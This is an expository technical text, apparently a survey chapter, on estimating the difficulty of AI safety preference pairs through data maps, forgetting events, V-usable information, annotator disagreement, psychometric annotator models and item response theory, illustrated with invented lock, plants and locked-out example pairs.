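Later work qualified both findings. Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, mapped 60,000 examples from SNLI and two similar datasets, WANLI and ANLI, and sorted them into four classes by confidence. They then trained models on sets of 4,000 examples. A mix of easy and medium examples gave 86.0% accuracy on SNLI, but a mix of the two hardest classes gave 33.6%, about the same as guessing among three labels. Training on the hard-to-learn third of WinoGrande had worked far better, perhaps because that set was larger and cleaner. On ANLI, the most difficult of the three datasets, medium and hard examples together gave the best result, though only by a couple of points.

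Snijders and colleagues also looked at the examples with the lowest confidence. In SNLI and WANLI, many had a wrong label or no clear answer. The ANLI examples had fewer such problems and seemed to need harder reasoning. One pairs a baseball player's 1989 date of birth with the statement that he is in his forties. The label, "contradiction", is correct, but the model has to do some arithmetic to reach it.

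### Three preference pairs over five epochs

We can map a preference pair in the same way, even though it has no class label, by using $\sigma(m)$, the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer is better.

Suppose a dataset consists mostly of refusals, and we follow three of its pairs. The first is the lock pair. In the second, the neighbour has asked the user to water the plants, but the chosen answer is still a refusal. In the third, the user is locked out of his own house, and the chosen answer helps him.

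| Pair | $\sigma(m)$ after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | easy-to-learn |
| Plants | 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.19 | ambiguous |
| Locked out | 0.20, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | hard-to-learn |

The regions mean something slightly different here than they do for a classifier. Every pair starts with a margin of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A pair that training barely affects stays near 0.5 with almost no variability, and none of the three regions describes it well. The locked-out pair has a probability of 0.20, or a margin of −1.39, so training has moved the model in the wrong direction on it. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.80 in each update, but the refusals elsewhere in the dataset outweigh it.

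The map also depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ were ten times smaller and the changes in log-probability were the same, the lock pair would have a confidence of 0.57 and the locked-out pair 0.47. The pairs would stay in the same order, but a fixed cut-off such as "below 0.25" would no longer select any pair.

### Learning a pair and losing it again

Confidence and variability don't depend on the order of the probabilities. If the probabilities for the plants pair had been 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, in that order, the pair would be at the same point on the map, but the model would have learned it gradually.

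Counting forgetting events separates the two cases. Swayamdipta and colleagues take the idea from Toneva and colleagues (2018). A forgetting event occurs when a model gets an example wrong after getting it right in an earlier epoch. With 0.5 as the boundary, the plants pair has a forgetting event in the third epoch, and the steady version has none. The locked-out pair also has none, because the model never ranked it correctly, so pairs like it need a separate category in the count.

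The learned step that Gao and colleagues use takes order into account, but it can treat pairs that are far apart on the map as the same. Their margin threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.60. The lock pair is above that from the first epoch. The plants pair rises above it twice and falls back twice, and the locked-out pair never reaches it, so these two pairs both count as unlearned.

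Forgetting was not a good basis for choosing data in the WinoGrande experiments. Training on a third of the data chosen this way gave 75.5% on WinoGrande, better than a random third but worse than the ambiguous third. On WSC it gave 84.8%, slightly below the random third.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* provides a coarser measurement for preference data by comparing two training stages. On HH-RLHF, a model trained first on harmlessness had a positive margin on 67.0% of harmlessness pairs. After a second stage on helpfulness, the share fell to 61.4%. The model must have forgotten at least 5.6% of the pairs, and probably more, since it may have learned others during the second stage. The reverse order did more damage, with only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs gaining margin during harmlessness training.

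On PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, the share of harmlessness pairs with a positive margin stayed at about 96% after helpfulness training, and the margin grew for 71.8% of the pairs. The average margin after the first stage was 14.1, compared with 0.9 on HH-RLHF, so these preferences were much stronger before helpfulness training. However, many of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are themselves unsafe, so keeping these preferences isn't quite the same as staying safe.

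### How much the input helps

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure difficulty without any training history. They fine-tune two copies of a model. The first, $g'$, trains normally. The second, $g$, trains on the same labels but with an empty input $\varnothing$, so it can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-usable information (PVI) of a held-out example is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the correct label:

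$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

The "V" stands for the family of models that both copies belong to. If a label makes up half of the data and the full model gives it a probability of 0.8, the PVI is 0.68 bits. A low PVI means the example is hard, and a negative PVI means the model would have predicted the label better without the input.

On SNLI, PVI closely tracked confidence. Easy-to-learn examples had the highest average PVI, hard-to-learn ones the lowest, and ambiguous ones fell in between. PVI therefore recovers the data map's confidence axis but not its variability axis. PVI also stabilizes early in training. With BERT, the values after one epoch correlated at 0.84 with those after five. So a long training history adds little to an estimate of average difficulty and is mainly useful for measuring variability.

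For preference pairs, PVI reduces to something familiar. Suppose the two answers appear in random order and a model has to identify the chosen one. With an empty input, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5. If $\sigma(m)$ is the full model's probability, the PVI is

$$1 + \log_2 \sigma(m)$$

which equals 1 minus the DPO loss divided by $\log 2$. When the scoring model hasn't trained on the pair, PVI ranks pairs in exactly the same order as validation loss.

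A different null model, which is given the two answers in a safety pair but not the prompt, is more informative. In a dataset full of refusals, this model can guess that the refusal is the chosen answer. When Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly removed the first sentence from each SNLI example, the second sentence alone still gave BERT about half of the usable information.

Say a model gives the chosen answer in the lock pair a probability of 0.95 without the prompt and 0.97 with it. The prompt adds only 0.03 bits, so this pair shows little about whether the model can recognise a harmful request. For the locked-out pair, suppose the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.20. The prompt adds 2 bits, even though the model still ranks the answers wrongly. Validation loss would show only that the first pair is easy and the second is hard.

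Such shortcuts occur in safety-related data. In a hate speech dataset that Ethayarajh and colleagues examined, the text contained 0.724 bits of usable information about the label, and 50 potentially offensive words accounted for 0.490 of those bits. All of their experiments were on classification, though *Pref-CTRL* (2026) cites their paper as the source of SHP, the Reddit preference dataset that Qi and colleagues used.

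### A map of preference data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment*, mapped UltraFeedback without following a model through training. For each prompt, they took answers from several models and scored each by its similarity to GPT-4o's answer. The map's two axes are the mean and variance of these scores. High variance here means that the answers differ from one another, whereas on the original map it means that one model's predictions kept changing.

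They divided the data into thirds and trained models on each, using either DPO or SimPO. For Llama-3-8B, the win rates, averaged over two benchmarks, were:

| Training data | DPO | SimPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 47.8 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Random third | 45.0 | 31.7 | 38.3 |
| High mean, low variance | 45.2 | 49.4 | 47.3 |
| Low mean, low variance | 42.2 | 31.7 | 36.9 |
| High variance | 39.4 | 28.1 | 33.7 |

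The high-mean third matched the full dataset on the combined average, a result Lee and colleagues emphasise. But almost all of its advantage over a random third came from SimPO, and with DPO it did no better than the random third.

The high-variance third did worst with both methods, but its pairs are probably not ambiguous in the original sense, so this does not necessarily contradict the original finding about ambiguous examples. When SimPO training began, the model already ranked most of these pairs correctly and by a wide margin, and this hardly changed. Many of them would be easy-to-learn on a map made from training history. The high-mean pairs started with low accuracy and small margins, and both grew during training.

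In this experiment, the most useful pairs began close together and then separated. That conflicts with Pang and colleagues, who found that training with DPO on pairs with small rating gaps converged more slowly and gave worse models. One possible reason is that the answers in a pair with a small gap may both be good or both be bad. Lee and colleagues' low-mean pairs also had small margins, but training on them produced no visible progress.

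Other studies also favour clear-cut pairs. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assumed access to a perfect reward model and found that training on pairs with larger reward gaps consistently gave better results, with the easiest 20% often matching the full dataset. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached a similar conclusion for both reward models and DPO. Both studies select pairs by reward gap, so they don't test variability over epochs. Still, the original advice to concentrate on ambiguous examples has little support so far for preference data.

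### Short training runs and the causes of low confidence

The original maps drew on five or six epochs, but preference training is often much shorter. *CapTrack* (2026) and *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* run DPO for one epoch at each stage, and *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) runs it for two. With one epoch, variability is zero for every pair. With two, it is half the difference between the pair's two probabilities, so a pair that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 has a variability of 0.20 and looks more ambiguous than the plants pair.

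More frequent measurements are a partial remedy. Snijders and colleagues recorded confidence every half epoch. Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest measuring every few steps after the unstable first steps, and they found that maps from shortened runs correlated well with those from full runs. During a first epoch, however, the model has trained on some pairs and not yet on others, so a pair may look hard only because it comes late in the epoch. Measuring held-out pairs avoids this problem, but it requires the same extra training runs as validation loss.

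A longer history still wouldn't explain why a pair has low confidence. Its label may be wrong. *RE-PO* (2025), which estimates the probability that each preference label is correct, gives one UltraFeedback label a probability of 0.037. That pair's prompt asks for a single number from 1 to 14. The chosen answer starts with the right number but adds a long series of unrelated problems, many with wrong solutions.

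A low-confidence pair may also be one on which reasonable people disagree, as they might about the plants pair. An audit of the labels can help identify both disputed and mislabelled pairs. Or the pair may be correct but rare, like the locked-out pair in a dataset full of refusals. Adding more pairs about people locked out of their own homes should raise that pair's confidence, whereas adding correctly labelled pairs similar to a mislabelled one should lower the mislabelled pair's confidence further.

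## Is a pair hard when people disagree about it?

Losses, margins and data maps are all computed using a pair's label as given. That label often comes from a few annotators, who may have disagreed about which answer was better. The pairs they disagreed on might be the hard ones.

### Scoring a split vote

The simplest score is the share of votes that went to the less popular answer, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.5 for an even split. Entropy is the other common choice. If a share $p$ of the annotators prefer the first answer, the entropy is

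$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which runs from 0 to 1 bit. With only two answers to choose from, both scores rank pairs in the same order.

The number of votes matters far more. Five votes allow only three levels of entropy: 0 for a 5–0 vote, 0.72 for 4–1 and 0.97 for 3–2. Three votes allow only two levels.

A small panel may also be unrepresentative. Suppose three out of five annotators prefer the refusal in the plants pair, where the user says he has permission but no key. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of all annotators who would prefer the refusal runs from 23% to 88%. If every share was equally likely beforehand, there is a 34% chance that most annotators would prefer the other answer. With 62 votes out of 104, nearly the same share, the interval narrows to 50–69%.

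Small panels can also make a disputed pair look settled. If 80% of annotators would choose the refusal, a panel of five chooses it unanimously about 33% of the time and splits 3–2 in either direction about 26% of the time. If annotators are evenly divided, a panel of three is still unanimous 25% of the time.

### Why annotators disagree

A 3–2 vote on the plants pair could have several causes. One annotator may have clicked without reading. The request may be ambiguous, since nothing in it proves that the neighbour gave permission. The labelling policy may not cover unverified claims of permission. Or the annotators may understand both the request and the policy but differ about how far to trust a stranger. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, subjective interpretation and plural values as sources of disagreement. But *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hateful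 and offensive posts, acknowledges that a 2–1 split might only mean that one annotator misread the post.

Asking the same person twice gives an idea of how much disagreement is noise. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 59% when their first preference had been slight and 74% when it had been strong. The scale allowed ties, so a change wasn't necessarily a reversal.

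We would expect a match rate of 68% from people who all favour the same answer but pick it only 80% of the time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A panel of five such people would split 3–2 about a quarter of the time, even though they have no real difference of opinion.

Judgments of harm are unstable too. *PluriHarms* (2026) is a dataset in which many people rate how harmful the same prompts are. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched it for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator rated one version of a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and the other 0.

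Dropping the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, because those annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Some of that link may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, a difficulty score based on votes would depend heavily on who was on the panel.

*Diverging Preferences* comes to a more charitable view of annotators. It covers two datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% and 24% of the pairs, not counting cases where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. The researchers then sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause, and a pair could have more than one:

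| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

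The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and unclear requests, and that annotator error explains few of them. But they assigned the causes by reading the pairs, which can show that one answer is much longer than the other but not whether an annotator would vote the same way next week. They also agreed only moderately about the causes (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.68 and 0.62).

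The table suggests that when annotators disagree about a safety pair, the reason often has little to do with safety. They may all want the model to refuse but disagree about whether it should also lecture the user.

### Reward margins on disputed pairs

If disagreement and small margins measured the same kind of difficulty, reward models would give disputed pairs small margins. In theory, this should happen when a Bradley-Terry reward model trains on every individual vote, because the margin that best fits a 3–2 split is $\log(3/2)$, or about 0.41, while a unanimous vote pushes the margin up without limit. When the model trains only on the majority label, split and unanimous votes both push the margin up without limit.

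Reward models gave disputed pairs margins similar to those of agreed pairs, even when the models had trained on every vote. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, gave an average margin of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

*Diverging Preferences* also tested whether a small margin identifies strongly disputed pairs. It used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Every ordinary reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so the disputed pairs had, if anything, slightly larger margins. The test used mostly harmless requests and explicit reward models, and DPO's implicit margins might behave differently. Still, the result gives no reason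 to think that selecting small-margin pairs, as Qi and colleagues do, also selects the pairs people disagree about.

A small margin can be appropriate either because two refusals are nearly identical and nobody minds which one wins, or because one answer is a refusal, the other is a set of instructions, and half of the annotators strongly prefer each. To distinguish these cases, the researchers trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, so that a divisive answer can have a high variance. These models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicts the whole distribution of annotators' scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but still too unreliable to replace extra votes.

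*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that preference data alone can't determine both the means and the variances, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The paper's method adds two "anchors", extra information that fixes the scale. The method outperformed others on four datasets with divided preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

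All of this work requires the individual votes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2 at first included only average scores, and urges other developers to publish each annotator's ratings, as HelpSteer2 now does. The original release also left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so anyone who used it to measure difficulty never saw them.

AI judges are as decisive as reward models. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A wide gap between a judge's scores can therefore make a disputed safety pair look easy, and the judge may favour the answer the developer wants the model to avoid.

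### Safety ratings from a hundred people

Few safety datasets have enough ratings to measure disagreement well, since most annotation projects collect only three to five per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one that does, built from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The other part has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from people in India and the United States.

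Each person in the first part answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a "yes" to any of them counted as an unsafe verdict. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The two groups seem to have applied different standards, which is plausible because the experts also write the rating guidelines. Carelessness alone is unlikely to skew a majority of 104 votes so consistently in one direction. More votes would make the crowd's verdict more precise but would not bring it closer to the developer's policy.

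Even with this many ratings, Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to tell sincere differences of belief from rater error and badly designed questions. The ratings in DICES are also of single replies, so they can't show how often people disagree about a safety pair. Raters might vote unanimously on a pair of unsafe replies if one is clearly worse.

### When annotators agree about something else

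A unanimous vote on which answer is better doesn't mean the winner is safe. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested this with doctors and other clinicians, who chose between two AI answers to a medical question and also scored both answers on safety criteria. Across 5,168 comparisons, the preferred answer scored worse on a given criterion in only 2.1% to 4.0% of votes, but it scored no better in 39% to 46%. In 19.8% of votes, it had no advantage on any criterion.

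Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did, but clarity and completeness can also matter for safety in medicine. Many of the votes without a safety signal may have been between two equally safe answers. The questions were medical, so the percentages may not carry over to harmful requests, but the same problem applies there because a preference vote records only which answer won, not why.

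Two of the most widely used sources of safety pairs, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, have this problem on a large scale. In the audit by Kumar and colleagues, the AI judge's verdicts imply roughly these shares of each kind of pair:

| The judge's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer safe, rejected answer unsafe | 16% | 8% |
| Both answers unsafe | 82% | 5% |
| Both answers safe | 2% | 85% |
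| Chosen answer unsafe, rejected answer safe | 0.3% | 2% |

Figures from Kumar and colleagues imply that very few PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are labelled the wrong way round, although their paper describes the labels as "effectively inverted". Most of the pairs don't contain a safe answer, while most pairs in HH-RLHF don't contain an unsafe one.

If the judge was as lenient here as it was when compared with human annotators, the share of unsafe chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF is higher than the table shows, and some HH-RLHF pairs that the judge counted as safe on both sides contain an unsafe answer.

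Any difficulty score that uses the raw labels has these problems too. If a pair's labels are swapped, its margin has the wrong sign. A model that has learned to refuse will have a high loss on that pair, so the pair looks hard because the model is behaving well. If both answers are unsafe, a low loss means only that the model can separate the milder answer from the worse one. If both are safe, the loss mostly reflects helpfulness or style.

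The similarity score that Kumar and colleagues use is also affected when both answers in a pair are unsafe. Suppose the model refuses a request, and its refusal has a similarity of 0.80 to the safe answer and 0.30 to the unsafe one. The score is the difference, 0.50, so the pair is easy. If both answers are unsafe, the similarities might be 0.30 and 0.28. The score is then 0.02, and the pair looks hard even though the model gave the same refusal.

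Counting votes wouldn't reveal any of this, because annotators who must pick the more helpful answer can agree unanimously that a refusal is worse, which gives an entropy of 0. The safety of each answer therefore has to be checked separately before any score on the pair means much. Kumar and colleagues released the pairs that passed their check as a dataset called PiKacHHU and used it to test a new training method.

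### Separating the pair from the annotator

A raw vote split depends on both the pair and the people who happened to judge it. Statistical models can separate the two effects if the data records who cast each vote.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, assume that every item has a correct label that nobody has revealed. The probability that annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly is

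$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the annotator's skill and $\beta_j$, which is always positive, is the item's ease. The difficulty is $1/\beta_j$. On a very hard item, $\beta_j$ is close to 0 and even a skilled annotator is right only about half the time. An annotator with zero skill is guessing, and one with negative skill tends to give the wrong label. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the correct labels from the current skills and difficulties, and re-estimating the skills and difficulties from those labels.

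Suppose one skilled annotator ($\alpha = 2$) and two careless ones ($\alpha = 0.3$) label the lock pair. Its ease is 1.5, so the skilled annotator is right with probability 0.95 and each careless one with probability 0.61. If the skilled annotator prefers the refusal and the other two prefer the instructions, a majority vote picks the instructions. The model instead adds the log-odds, with 3 for the refusal and 0.45 against it from each careless annotator, for a total of 2.1. That gives the refusal an 89% chance of being correct. If the plants pair has an ease of 0.2, the same three votes give the refusal only a 57% chance.

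Whitehill and colleagues tested the model on 160 photographs of smiles, which 20 online workers had labelled as genuine or merely social. Its labels matched those of certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority vote. In a simulation where half of the images were hard, its error rate was 4.5%, compared with 11.2% for majority vote and 8.4% for a model that estimated labellers' skill but not image difficulty.

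The psychometric model's weakness for safety data is that it assumes each pair has one correct label. Suppose a minority of annotators consistently think that an AI should help with requests like the one in the plants pair. The psychometric model can only treat them as unskilled, or as people who get the answer backwards, in which case it counts their votes for the other side. That is right for someone who misread the instructions, but it misrepresents someone with different values.

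Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, start from a different assumption, that annotators have different thresholds. They asked 11,143 people to answer ten questions about social media comments, of which there were 50,070 in all. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. In their model,

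$$\log\frac{P(\text{response } k)}{P(\text{response } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful comment $n$ is, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$ (how hateful a comment must be before people say yes), $\alpha_j$ is the severity of annotator $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the extra step needed to reach response $k$. Somewhat confusingly, an annotator with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful.

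For a yes-or-no question with $\tau = 0$, take a comment with $\theta = 1$ and a question with $\delta = 0.5$. An annotator with a severity of −1 says yes with probability 0.82, and one with a severity of 1 says yes with probability 0.38. A panel of annotators like the first would usually find the comment hateful, while a panel like the second usually wouldn't. After adjusting for severity, the model should give the comment about the same score with either panel. Kennedy and colleagues therefore require annotators to apply their own standards consistently, but not to agree with one another.

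Difficulty is also a property of different things in the two models: the item being labelled in the first, and the survey question in the second, where a comment has only a position on the hate speech scale. To apply the second model to safety pairs, a developer could have annotators rate the harmfulness of each answer separately and treat a pair as hard when its two scores are close. This would measure how hard the answers are to tell apart, without the effect of the panel's strictness.

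Estimating annotators' severity requires their work to overlap, so anonymous votes from a different panel for every pair wouldn't be enough. Kennedy and colleagues gave each person 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set, and reached a reliability of 94% for both the comments' scores and the annotators' severities.

A single severity per annotator can also be too simple. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the same psychometric model to nine language models acting as annotators. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human did. Their thresholds also depended on the group a comment targeted, shifting significantly in 82 of 126 combinations of language model and group. For comments about Muslims, every language model's threshold was lower than its overall severity would predict.

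The language models also agreed with one another about violence (alpha = 0.76), even though they used the response options for that question in an inconsistent order. So close agreement between AI annotators doesn't show that their ratings form a sensible scale.

### Should disagreement count as difficulty?

The best argument for counting disputed pairs as hard is that a model can't reliably learn a distinction that people can't draw. Toborek and colleagues found that disputed examples tended to have higher loss, though in a task about sentence meaning. Disputed pairs may also show where the policy is unclear, which is where a developer would most want to know how the model behaves. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that training on majority labels makes models overconfident on disputed inputs, though its evidence comes from a single dataset and a small, older model.

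However, people can disagree about a pair that is easy to learn. Suppose half of the annotators would refuse the request in the plants pair and half would help. If the developer decides that the model should help and labels every similar pair that way, the model may learn the rule quickly because the labels are consistent, even though the annotators still disagree. People can also agree about a pair that is hard to learn, such as the lock pair in a language that the model barely knows.

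The second argument seems stronger for safety pairs. A split vote shows that the label is uncertain, but it is a poor guide to how hard the pair will be for a model. The reward-margin results support this, since the disputed pairs didn't appear to be hard for the models. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to group safety pairs by disagreement, train a model on each group and compare how often the trained models comply with harmful requests.

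Until someone runs it, the vote split is most useful as a reason to find out why people disagree. A developer can show some annotators the same pair again a few days later. If they often change their minds, the split is at least partly noise, and more votes will help. If they stick to their answers, the developer can add the missing detail to the request or the missing rule to the policy, then collect new votes. If the split remains after both changes, the annotators probably have different values, and the developer has to decide what the model should do.

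## How does item response theory estimate difficulty?

Kennedy and colleagues' severity model comes from item response theory (IRT). To apply IRT to language models, researchers start with a table that has a row for each model, called a respondent, and a column for each prompt, called an item. Each cell holds 1 if the model's answer was safe and 0 if it was unsafe. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) codes the answers in six safety benchmarks this way. A model's ability is how readily it gives the answer scored as safe.

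### What a pass rate leaves out

The simplest measure of a prompt's difficulty is its pass rate, the share of models that answer it safely. Take eight invented models, listed from safest to least safe:

| Model | Safe answers to 20 other prompts | Lock request | Plants request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 7 | 0 | 0 |
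| G | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both requests have a pass rate of 50%, but the four models that refuse the lock request are also the four that do best on the other prompts. The four that refuse the plants request are scattered through the list, perhaps because the answer depends mostly on whether a model believes users who say they have permission. We would therefore expect a ninth model that refused the lock request to do well on the other prompts, but we could predict little from its refusal of the plants request.

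### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic model or 1PL. It gives the probability that model $i$ responds safely to prompt $j$ as

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty responds safely half of the time. One unit higher, it does so 73% of the time.

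The Rasch model assumes that every prompt separates safer models from less safe ones equally well, so when every model has answered every prompt, a prompt's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models passed it. The lock and plants requests would get the same difficulty, and ranking all the prompts by difficulty would give the same order as ranking them by pass rate. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) fitted Rasch models to two language tasks and found that difficulty was very close to the percentage of correct answers but not identical. They attribute the gap to the pattern of right and wrong answers. But Rasch difficulty estimates don't depend on that pattern when every model has answered every item, so their approximate fitting method is a likelier cause.

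The Rasch model is more useful when the table is missing some responses. If only models A to D had answered a prompt, its pass rate would make it look too easy, and the Rasch model corrects for that.

To tell the lock request from the plants request we need the two-parameter model, or 2PL:

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

The new parameter $a_j$ is the prompt's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability of a safe response rises with ability around the prompt's difficulty. For a prompt with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5, models with abilities of −1, 0 and 2 respond safely with probabilities of about 0.10, 0.32 and 0.90. If the discrimination were 0.3, the probabilities would be about 0.39, 0.46 and 0.61, so a single answer would hardly distinguish the three models.

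The three-parameter model (3PL) also has a floor, $c_j$, which makes the probability of a correct response $c_j + (1-c_j)\,\sigma(a_j(\theta_i - b_j))$. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains the floor as the chance that a minimally capable model gets the item right. On a safety prompt, a lenient judge could produce such a floor.

In the 2PL, prompts with the same pass rate can have different difficulties. Suppose abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 40% of models pass each of two prompts. If the first prompt has a discrimination of 1.5 and the second 0.3, their difficulties are about 0.4 and 1.4. The second is higher because its pass probability rises so slowly with ability that it reaches 50% only at a high ability. A list of the hardest prompts by 2PL difficulty may therefore include many that rank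 high only because they separate models poorly.

### How much one answer adds

Fisher information measures how much an answer to a prompt narrows down a model's ability. For the 2PL it is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

The information from a response peaks where the model's ability equals the prompt's difficulty, because the outcome is then least predictable. For a prompt with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5, the peak is $1.5^2 \times 0.25$, or 0.56. The information falls to 0.49 for a model with an ability of 0, and to 0.19 for a model at −1 or 2. If the discrimination were 0.3, the peak would be about 0.02.

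Information adds up over prompts, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. For a standard error of 0.3, we would need about 20 prompts like this one for a model with an ability of 0.5, but 58 for a model with an ability of 2.

The same formula works for estimating difficulty. If we knew the discrimination and the models' abilities, we could add up the information over all the models that answered the prompt. A hundred models at an ability of 0.5 would give a standard error of 0.13 for the prompt's difficulty, but a hundred at 3.5 would give 0.64. So when nearly every model refuses a prompt, we know only roughly how easy it is.

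### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

In practice we know neither the abilities nor the difficulties, so we have to estimate both from the same table. The most direct method is joint maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed table most probable. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) do this by finding the best abilities with the item parameters fixed, then the best item parameters with the abilities fixed, and repeating until the values settle.

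Joint estimation gives biased difficulties when the number of prompts is fixed, even with an unlimited number of models. Each new model adds another ability to estimate without making the other ability estimates more precise, and the errors in those estimates carry over into the difficulties. With two prompts, fitting the Rasch model this way makes the gap between their difficulties twice as wide as it should be. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, reject joint estimation for this reason. The bias is much smaller for benchmarks with hundreds of prompts, where each model's ability is estimated fairly precisely.

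Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the flaw by not estimating individual abilities at first. It treats them as random draws from a distribution, usually the standard normal $\phi$, and averages over all the possible values:

$$L(a,b) = \prod_i \int \prod_j P_{ij}^{\,x_{ij}}\,(1-P_{ij})^{1-x_{ij}}\;\phi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the 2PL probability for a model of ability $\theta$. The usual algorithm starts with a guess at the item parameters. For each model, it computes the probability of each ability on a grid, given the model's answers. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses a grid of 41 points from −4 to 4. The algorithm then refits each prompt's curve, using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the parameters stop changing.

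Each model gets its own ability estimate only after that. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the most probable value given the model's answers and a standard normal prior.

Two models with the same pass rate can get different ability scores. Suppose the lock request has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5, and the plants request has a discrimination of 0.2 and a difficulty of 0. A model that refuses only the lock request gets an ability score of 0.59, while one that refuses only the plants request gets −0.26, though each passes one of the two prompts.

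Marginal estimation depends on the assumed distribution of abilities, and a normal curve may describe language models poorly. Model abilities may be skewed or clustered, according to *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). For example, a table might hold thirty heavily safety-trained models, thirty with almost no safety training, and few in between.

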